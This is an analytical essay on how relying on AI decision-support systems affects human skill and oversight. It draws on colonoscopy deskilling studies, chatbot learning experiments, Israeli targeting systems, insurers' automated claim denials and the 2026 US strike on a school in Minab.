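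A bank could lose its ability to assess borrowers in several ways. A loan officer with 20 years' experience may get worse at it after five years of confirming the system's scores. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, calls this loss of an existing skill "de-skilling". It considers de-skilling the most visible kind of loss, because earlier assessments show what the person could do, and in principle the easiest to reverse.

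A loan officer who joined last year may never learn to assess a borrower without the system, and has no earlier unaided results that would reveal the gap. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. If a tenth of the bank's officers leave each year, fewer than half of those who once worked without the system will remain after seven years.

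The bank can also lose the ability to decide without the system, even if every officer keeps their skills. If it cuts a department from 100 people to ten and stops updating its manual procedures, the ten cannot process all the applications by hand.

To measure the effect on individuals, *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a "skilling effect", λ, which amounts to:

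λ = quality of a person's unaided decisions after using the system − quality of their unaided decisions if they had never used it

A negative λ means deskilling. A trainee whose unaided accuracy rises from 60% to 70% is still worse off if she would have reached 80% if she had trained without the system. Researchers can't observe what she would have reached, so they have to estimate it from earlier performance or a comparison group.

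### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with examinations done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

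Before they had the software, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. After its introduction, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without it. The confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

Patients were randomly assigned to days with or without AI, but not to the months before or after, so something else may have changed. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the waiting-list patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera,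 which would have helped to settle this.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a further objection, that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The objection is weak for adenomas overall, because the number per examination fell by a fifth and the drop only narrowly missed statistical significance. It is stronger for advanced adenomas, whose number hardly changed.

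With the software, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. They may have become less attentive even when the AI was on, or the patients may have changed. The fall in unaided detection was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, and the men's drop could be chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as would happen if those early results had been partly luck.

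If the fall was real, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of nearly 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. A habit of waiting for the AI's marker could form quickly and perhaps disappear quickly, though it would be just as bad for a patient examined in the meantime. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) were among those who wrote to the journal about the study. In the published reply, Budzyń and colleagues said they had meant the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

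### When Norwegian doctors stopped using AI

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

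| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on days without AI) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the harm may fade after doctors stop using the software. If so, the risk is greater for a hospital with AI in only some of its rooms than for one whose software fails for a month.

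But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. They also did no better with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors gained many months of ordinary practice during the trial, which could have hidden a negative λ. Three of these seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

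A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls this reassuring, although Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve anyway over three years.

### Learning with the answers at hand

Experiments with chatbots can measure λ more directly, because researchers can randomly withhold the AI from some participants. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments. In the second, 585 people solved fraction problems. About half had a chatbot for 11 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. They got 71% of those three right, compared with 77% for people who had worked alone throughout. The session took about 15 minutes, and participants weren't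 paid more for right answers.

Those who had mostly asked the chatbot for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications scored 76%. People chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may simply have been less motivated. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where how much people kept reasoning on their own predicted their later skill better than how often they asked for help. According to *Brainrot* (2026), Shen and Tamkin's trial with 52 novice software engineers also found weaker understanding and debugging among those who had AI, especially if they used it passively.

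Using AI can also make people better at working on their own. Reyes describes a randomised experiment in which university students who had used AI wrote better essays without it a week later. The improvement was larger for students who had asked it to explain concepts, while those who had let it write the text lost their early gains in quality once they no longer had it. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz describes a trial in which law students who used AI early in a task later did better without it.

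Some workplace evidence suggests that people can learn from a system's advice. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of about 5,000 customer-service agents, in which AI advice raised the productivity of novices and low-skilled workers by 34%. That gain alone doesn't show that they learned anything, but agents who had used the tool for longer kept some of their extra speed when software outages made it unavailable. The tool suggested replies based on what successful agents did, so the novices may have learned from those examples.

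Self-reports are more pessimistic. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) quotes a cancer doctor who compares professional skill to a muscle that shrinks with less use. Such accounts can reveal a problem before test results do, but they don't measure it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and found that they became less confident in solving problems alone, which it describes as skill erosion. But their confidence could also have fallen because they now compare themselves with a very capable machine.

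Nobody seems to have measured how a profession changes when its newcomers start with these tools. Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) reports that AI is eliminating some of the entry-level work that trains junior lawyers. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *AI Won’t Replace Junior Lawyers. It Will Give Them Better Work* (2026) predicts that firms will have more work for them. Both could be right if the new work teaches juniors less about checking a contract line by line.

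### What pilots forget

This problem has existed in aviation for longer than in most fields. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested airline pilots' manual flying in a simulator and found that their performance depended more on recent practice than on time since flight school.

Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they had. The pilots, including those who said they rarely practised, could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. A person who approves a system's recommendations needs the same kind of thinking when one doesn't fit the facts.

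### Military staffs

No public study seems to have tested whether intelligence analysts or planners get worse without the systems they now use, so conclusions about the military rest on inference. Software has taken over early work such as watching drone video, which was often miserable but presumably taught analysts what an ordinary farm or market looks like from above. A junior officer who spent hours preparing the Transportation Command's daily summary also learned which ports and airfields tended to have problems. An application now writes the summary, which saves that time, but officers will have to learn about the ports and airfields some other way.

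The risk to the organisation is easier to see. If the 18th Airborne Corps really can do with about 20 people what once took 2,000, those 20 could not keep up that pace without Maven, however skilled they were. An enemy could cut off their access by jamming or hacking, and a contract dispute, like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, could also disrupt their work.

Armed forces train for degraded conditions, meaning a loss of communications, satellite navigation or other systems. The US Naval Academy dropped its teaching of navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could interfere with GPS. The US Army tells units to practise with jammed signals. This training helps when a system goes down, but an approver also has to cope with a system that is running normally and is wrong. Bainbridge noted that automatic control can hide a fault until it is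 too late to correct, and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. Staff who see a blank screen know to get out the paper maps, but they get no such cue when a target list has one outdated entry.

### Which skills can an approver give up?

Van de Sande and colleagues think "skill reallocation" may better describe what happened in Poland. If software reliably points out growths, doctors can watch each frame less closely and spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They compare this to relying on calculators and autopilot, and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is absent, degraded or misleading.

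Comparing a decision-support system to a calculator is generous to the system, because a calculator almost never gets a sum wrong and nobody needs long division to catch its mistakes. For the same reason, a loan officer can safely forget how to work out a debt ratio by hand. But she still needs to be able to tell whether a self-employed borrower's stated income is believable, since the software may have used that figure without checking it. A commander doesn't need to be able to search hours of video, but does need to see when an image fails to support its label and to know what further evidence to ask for. In general, people who approve a system's recommendations can give up the skills they wouldn't need even if the system were wrong, but they have to keep enough skill to judge a doubtful case for themselves from the original evidence.

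In some jobs, the skill that the software is meant to take over is also the one people need to catch its mistakes. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that doctors may end up looking for the AI's markings instead of for polyps, and so miss growths that the software doesn't recognise. Doctors can find those growths only by searching the bowel wall themselves, which is the work the software was supposed to take over.

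## Which decisions are made before the recommendation appears?

By the time an approver sees a recommendation, other people have made many of the decisions behind it. They chose which data the system would use, what would count as a target or a risk, and how high a score had to be for the system to flag someone. They also chose which options the approver would see and how many approvers to employ. Each of these choices can affect thousands of cases, while an approver decides one case at a time.

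A bank that wants software to flag "bad risks" has to decide whether this means only people who never repay or also people who pay a month late. If late payers count, the software will tend to flag people with irregular incomes, such as seasonal workers, many of whom would have repaid in full. A loan officer who sees a high score for a fruit picker can check the applicant's payslips, but they will only confirm that his income is irregular. Nothing in the file shows that a manager chose the broader definition two years ago.

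The options a system displays also limit the user's decision. A claims handler who can click only "pay" or "refuse" may refuse a claim that needed one more document. A targeting program that suggests three munitions for a building leaves out the option of waiting until the people inside go home. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (Dorsey, 2026) points out that commanders may see a few recommended options without knowing how many others existed or how the system ranked them.

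### What a threshold decides

Suppose software screens 10,000 people for membership of a group to which 200 of them belong. At a strict threshold, it detects 90% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Loosening the threshold raises these rates to 95% and 3%.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 180 | 190 |
| Members missed | 20 | 10 |
| Non-members flagged | 98 | 294 |
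| Total flagged | 278 | 484 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 35% | 61% |

In general, if a share *p* of the population belongs to the group, and the software flags a share *d* of members and a share *f* of non-members, the share of flags that are wrong is:

(1 − *p*)*f* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Many of the flags are wrong because non-members outnumber members 49 to one, so an error rate of even 1% among non-members produces 98 false flags. A vendor could truthfully call the software 98.8% accurate at the strict threshold, because it classifies 9,882 of the 10,000 people correctly.

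The looser threshold adds 206 people to the list, only ten of whom are members. Whoever loosens it accepts about 20 more false alarms for each additional member found. That could be reasonable if a flag leads to a second blood test, but terrible if it leads to an air strike. An approver who reads one file at a time has no part in that decision.

Approvers can catch some of the false alarms. If they catch half at the strict threshold, 49 remain. At the looser threshold, they would have to catch 83% to leave only 49, and they would have 74% more files to read.

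### Minutes per decision

Suppose 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift, for a total of 240 hours a day. They have 14.4 minutes per item if the system sends them 1,000 items a day, and 2.9 minutes if it sends 5,000. The staffing is invented, but the volumes match Manson's figures for what Maven could process before and after it gained language models.

A reviewer with 14 minutes for each item could open the original image, check its date and ask a colleague about it, but with under three minutes she can probably read only the system's summary. To keep the longer review, her organisation would need to have 100 reviewers instead of 20, or send the 20 only the 1,000 most important items. An organisation that increases the number of items and changes nothing else has chosen shallower reviews, even if its rules still require a person to approve every item.

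### The Gospel and Lavender

The best-known military example comes from Israel's war in Gaza, where the army has used the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to propose buildings as targets and Lavender to propose people. Most of what the public knows about both comes from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* relays an earlier +972 report that the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically". Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new technology had produced 100 a day.

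*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) relies on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Lavender system learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people.

According to these officers, the army reserved the category of "human target" for senior commanders before the war. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the army extended it to every member of the groups' military wings, however junior. This created far more potential targets than analysts could research by hand, which gave the army a reason to rely on software. Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil-defence workers in the training data. Lavender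 could then give a high score to a rescue worker whose phone use resembled that of those civil-defence workers.

The total of 37,000 also depended on the threshold. One officer said the numbers changed all the time, depending on how the army defined a Hamas operative. Another said that on days with too few targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold. If Lavender's scores were at all informative, the people added on those days were more likely to have been misidentified than those already on the list.

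About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave sweeping approval for officers to use Lavender's lists. An error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 mistakes among 37,000 people, but a sample measures the error rate only for the threshold and definition in force when it is taken. Staff were also checking for affiliation with Hamas, not whether the law allowed an attack.

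Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes a passage in which one source said officers would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. At that pace, 20 reviewers could get through all 37,000 names in a single shift. Their check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man who had the same name as a militant or had acquired a militant's old phone, both of which Abraham lists among the system's known errors. The army didn't require officers to examine the intelligence behind the score.

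Other choices determined who would die alongside the target. A third system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a target came home, often to his family. Officers told Abraham that in the early weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

The army denied much of this in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024. It said it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Such directives could exist even if analysts spent 20 seconds on a target, as the officers claimed, because staff under pressure can ignore a rule. But the two accounts conflict on whether Lavender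 made predictions.

In December 2024 the Washington Post, like the officers, described Lavender as giving a percentage score for how likely someone was to belong to a militant group. But it also reported that army rules had at first required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a prediction, and that the army cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier told the paper that some poorly trained troops had attacked people without any such support. If this is right, the rules still required more than a quick check of the target's sex, though not all units followed them.

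The New York Times reported the same month that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The army acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the attack, but said its forces had followed the law. These accounts depend heavily on anonymous sources, and no outsider has been able to check how many people the army attacked after Lavender marked them. If the officers are right, the people who widened the definition, lowered the threshold and permitted up to 20 civilian deaths had already decided most of the outcome, and an approver with 20 seconds contributed very little.

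### Bulk denials at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna uses a program called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to check whether the procedure on a bill fits the patient's diagnosis. If Cigna's rules don't accept the combination, the claim goes to a company doctor to reject. Cigna therefore decides which procedures fit which diagnoses before the program checks a claim, and that decision applies to every patient.

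The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors were signing these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) repeats its main figures of more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022 and an average of 1.2 seconds for each. That adds up to 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 70 doctors over the two months.

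Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple tool for checking the codes on common, low-cost procedures, and that it pays most of the claims automatically. Cigna also said the review doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment, though it can leave a patient with the bill. A doctor may be able to spot a plainly wrong code in less than five minutes, but can't discover that a patient had an unusual reason for needing the test without opening the file.

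Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd of the federal court in Sacramento let part of the case go ahead. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he allowed claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and competed unfairly, because Cigna's own requirements called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) adds that he dismissed the claims for denial of benefits but let the patients amend them. He also accepted that three of the patients lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Patients may find it hard to prove that PxDx was used, since a denial letter needn't mention the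 software.

Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). On 30 October the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. The court has not yet decided whether Cigna's reviews were adequate. Cigna also faces a second suit over PxDx in Connecticut.

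### Predicted stays at UnitedHealth

UnitedHealth uses a tool called nH Predict for older Americans in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the government's health insurance. It estimates, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. If some of those patients went home early because their insurer stopped paying, the tool's estimates would reflect past insurance decisions as well as medical need.

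The lead plaintiff in the lawsuit over nH Predict is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at 91. UnitedHealth covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off coverage.

UnitedHealth Group replies in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that only doctors deny coverage and that they don't rely on nH Predict to do so. About 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and similar professionals, oversee patients' continuing stays. They can approve more days but can't refuse them, so they pass doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors. The coordinators use nH Predict to prepare for a patient's discharge and to help choose the date of their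 next review, although the company says the date is ultimately up to them.

Even on this account, the prediction can influence the outcome, because it affects when someone reviews the case. Suppose two patients recover at the same speed, but the tool predicts 15 days for one and 25 for the other. If their coordinators schedule reviews to match, the first patient could lose coverage ten days earlier. An earlier review does no harm if the doctor always judges the medical evidence correctly, since a patient who still needs care will keep it. But the doctor could make a mistake at any review, and the first patient faces that risk sooner, when she is weaker than the second patient will be at his review.

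Targets for staff could matter more than the dates. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the health news site STAT that managers wanted patients' stays to be within 1% of the predicted days. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so staff could realistically meet this target only as an average across many patients. According to Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the original complaint alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who didn't follow the model. If so, a coordinator who was formally free to approve more days would have had good reason not to. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies nearly all the allegations.

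Social media posts often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That number comes from the complaint and is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, out of 100,000 denials, patients appealed 200 and won 180. Nobody tested the other 99,800. They may contain fewer mistakes, since patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but some of those patients may have been too ill to do so. HEALTH CARE un-covered cites federal investigators who found that about 95% of appealed denials of nursing stays ended in approval across Medicare Advantage, compared with 97% for those handled by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool. The small gap suggests that the problem may lie as much in how these insurers review nursing care as in one algorithm.

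A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) notes. The company brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time as its software, so we can't tell from the increase alone which of them caused it.

The March 2026 order leaves open whether nH Predict decides coverage, but it requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about choices made before a recommendation appears. These include what the company built the tool to achieve, whether it meant the tool to replace doctors' decisions, and how it evaluated its care coordinators. The company does not have to hand over the source code or data. An earlier ruling had dismissed most of the case because federal Medicare law overrides state claims. The remaining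 question is whether UnitedHealth broke its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. As of September 2026, the court had not certified a class. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

### Do numbers crowd out judgement?

Before an attack, a commander has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Dorsey argues that commanders cannot make this judgement with a formula, and that armed forces have long been tempted to look for one. During the Vietnam War, the United States used the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure its control of the countryside with figures such as enemy presence. Officials could manipulate the figures, and some inputs were subjective, so the results poorly reflected what was happening in the villages.

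Dorsey's main modern example is the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer needed a superior's approval for a strike. The United States intended this number to determine who made the decision, not whether the attack was lawful. Dorsey thinks it also acts as an anchor. An officer with a limit of 20 who receives an estimate of 18 may feel that the question is settled, although 18 deaths could be far too many to kill one junior fighter. The estimate also tends to leave out harm that is hard to count, such as displacement or lost livelihoods. Commanders are supposed to look for every feasible way to avoid harming civilians before asking how much harm is excessive, but a permitted number of deaths tempts them to skip that search. In her view, AI makes these problems worse by adding speed, volume and an appearance of precision.

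Defenders of explicit numbers can reply that officers who judge by intuition also have limits, but nobody can see them. One officer might accept five civilian deaths for killing a junior fighter and another 50, and an inspector would have trouble telling from their reports that they had applied different standards. In a 2018 paper on discrimination, Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued that algorithms can make such trade-offs easier to examine than human decisions do. People can object to Israel's reported limit of 20 because it is an explicit number. A force that records its estimates can also compare them with the deaths that follow, as Dorsey herself recommends.

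This reply is strongest when someone independent can see the numbers. The public learned about the limits in Gaza from anonymous officers and about UnitedHealth's 1% target from internal documents that reached journalists, so neither organisation invited the debate. Dorsey's opposing argument is legal and historical rather than experimental, and nobody seems to have tested whether commanders with a cut-off value judge worse than commanders without one. Experiments on anchoring do make her concern plausible. The Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine by 2018.

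Both sides should worry about how armed forces produce the estimate. According to the New York Times, the Israeli army often estimated the number of civilians in a building from phone use across the surrounding neighbourhood. If this method gave an estimate of 15 for a building where 40 people were sheltering, the strike would fall within a limit of 20, and an auditor who had only the army's records would find that the officer had followed the rules.

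## What went wrong in the strike on the school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, US missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Every detailed account so far traces the attack to a military database that still listed the building as part of a naval base, about ten years after a wall was built between them. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019, but nobody corrected the database, and the building passed through Maven and several human reviews under its old label. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry or publicly accepted responsibility, so most of what we know about events inside the US military comes from anonymous officials.

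### A school on a former base

The school building once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the wall separating the building from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. A later Bloomberg reconstruction, which also ran as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), gives 2017 as the latest date for the walls and separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

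The school was also easy to find online. It had a website, was active on social media, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). It did have ties to the Guard. It was one of more than 30 schools for families close to the Guard or other state bodies, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, in The Philadelphia Inquirer). Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others came from the town.

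### A correction that went nowhere

In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to Bloomberg's sources. A US official told AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but Bloomberg mentions only remarks about modifications. Identifying the building as a school should have been enough to take it off any target list, while a note about new walls would only have been a reason to look again.

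The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the main database, MIDB, as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing problems in 2020, so the Pentagon had almost six years' warning that entries like this one might be wrong.

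### How the building became a target

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, planned the opening attack in a hurry. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg, says talks with Iran collapsed shortly beforehand, leaving staff only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. The Guard's navy was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours, but Maven reduced much of the work to minutes.

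Albergotti's sources think the compound was already on a target list that Central Command had built over decades, so Maven probably didn't discover it. If they are right, the software turned an old entry into a current recommendation, which may have made the entry look more recently checked than it was.

The recommendation then went to human reviewers, who in American practice include intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. They reportedly remained highly confident throughout that the site was military. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 50% chance of missing such a mistake. If they check independently, all five will miss it about 3% of the time, but if they all rely on the same database entry, they may be no more likely to catch it than a single reviewer.

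Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* repeats CNN's earlier finding that senior commanders bypassed warnings about severely outdated intelligence on Iranian targets. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings appeared in the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

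Nobody from Central Command's civilian-protection team reviewed the site. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon launched a programme in 2022 to map where civilians were and analyse the risks to them before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and planners did not involve it. The team's reviews were not mandatory but had become routine.

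The cuts can't explain the whole failure, because the Minab entry was already wrong when the programme began and nobody had corrected it before the cuts. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, told AP that the cuts stopped the centre's work on the "no-strike lists" of hospitals, schools and other protected sites. But he also said that while he was there, people at the Pentagon knew the lists were out of date.

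No public account names the commander who approved the target or says how long the approval took. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether a person had verified the target, and no answer seems to be public.

### The attack and the number of dead

The missiles struck on a Saturday morning, which is a school day in Iran. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were phoning parents to come and collect their children. Prospect's *The US guided missile attack on a school in Minab* (2026) says the attack hit 13 selected structures: 12 in the Guard's compound, and the school. AP could confirm only that munitions struck at least five buildings. If the school was a separate aim point, as Prospect's account implies, the weapon hit what it was aimed at and a more accurate missile would not have helped.

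Estimates of the death toll range from 156 to 182. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Airwars identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

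The highest figure comes from adding the 168 children and 14 adults that Cohen attributes to Iranian state media. But AP reports that state media gave 168 as the total number of people killed, so someone may have mistaken that total for the number of children. Airwars' count is probably the most reliable because it is based on individual names.

### What each account blames

| Account | Main explanation | Basis |
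|---|---|---|
| Albergotti for Semafor, March | People failed to update the target data, and AI did not cause the error | Former military officials and others, mostly unnamed |
| CNN, July | Senior commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Three unnamed sources |
| Bloomberg, September | Old data, haste, cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on Maven | Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry |
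| Palantir, September | No evidence that its software was at fault | A company spokesperson |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | The United States failed to do everything feasible to verify the target | Its own report |
| David Petraeus, October | A person made the final decision | His own belief |

Semafor's and Bloomberg's accounts of AI's role in the strike can both be right, though they seem to disagree. The wrong label came from the database, and nobody has shown that Maven misidentified the building. But Bloomberg's sources say some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. If that expectation made them check less carefully, they showed automation bias.

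Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the data in Maven. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. Palantir could therefore be right about its obligations even if the staff relied on Maven for a check it was never meant to perform.

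CNN's account is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's. If the Minab record carried a warning, staff could have known without Maven that it was old. The people who saw the warning may not have been those who trusted Maven, or so many Iranian records may have carried the same warning that commanders stopped taking it seriously. The inquiry could probably settle this by checking who opened the record and what was on the screen.

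Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said at a conference on 23 October that he believed a human made the final call in the strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He left the army in 2011, so he was presumably speaking from experience rather than from knowledge of this case. Admiral Brad Cooper, the current head of Central Command, had said in March that humans "always make final decisions", as quoted in TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*. None of the accounts above claims that software launched the attack by itself. It is harder to determine whether the person who approved it knew anything about the building beyond its database entry.

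The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, Hindustan Times reports. The mission said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The White House dismissed the report and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

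Palantir has a commercial reason to blame the data, and officials who opposed the staffing cuts have a reason to emphasise them. Independent researchers can check the satellite images, the school's website, the names of the dead and the missile fragments, which weapons analysts identified as parts of a Tomahawk. Accounts of the bypassed warnings and the staff's expectations of Maven still come from unnamed sources.

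### The unpublished inquiry

Within a week of the attack, the military's first two damage reviews indicated that the United States was responsible. A general from outside Central Command then led a separate investigation and submitted an initial report in April, according to members of Congress. Central Command has held it since. A US official told CNN that the report was delayed for further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

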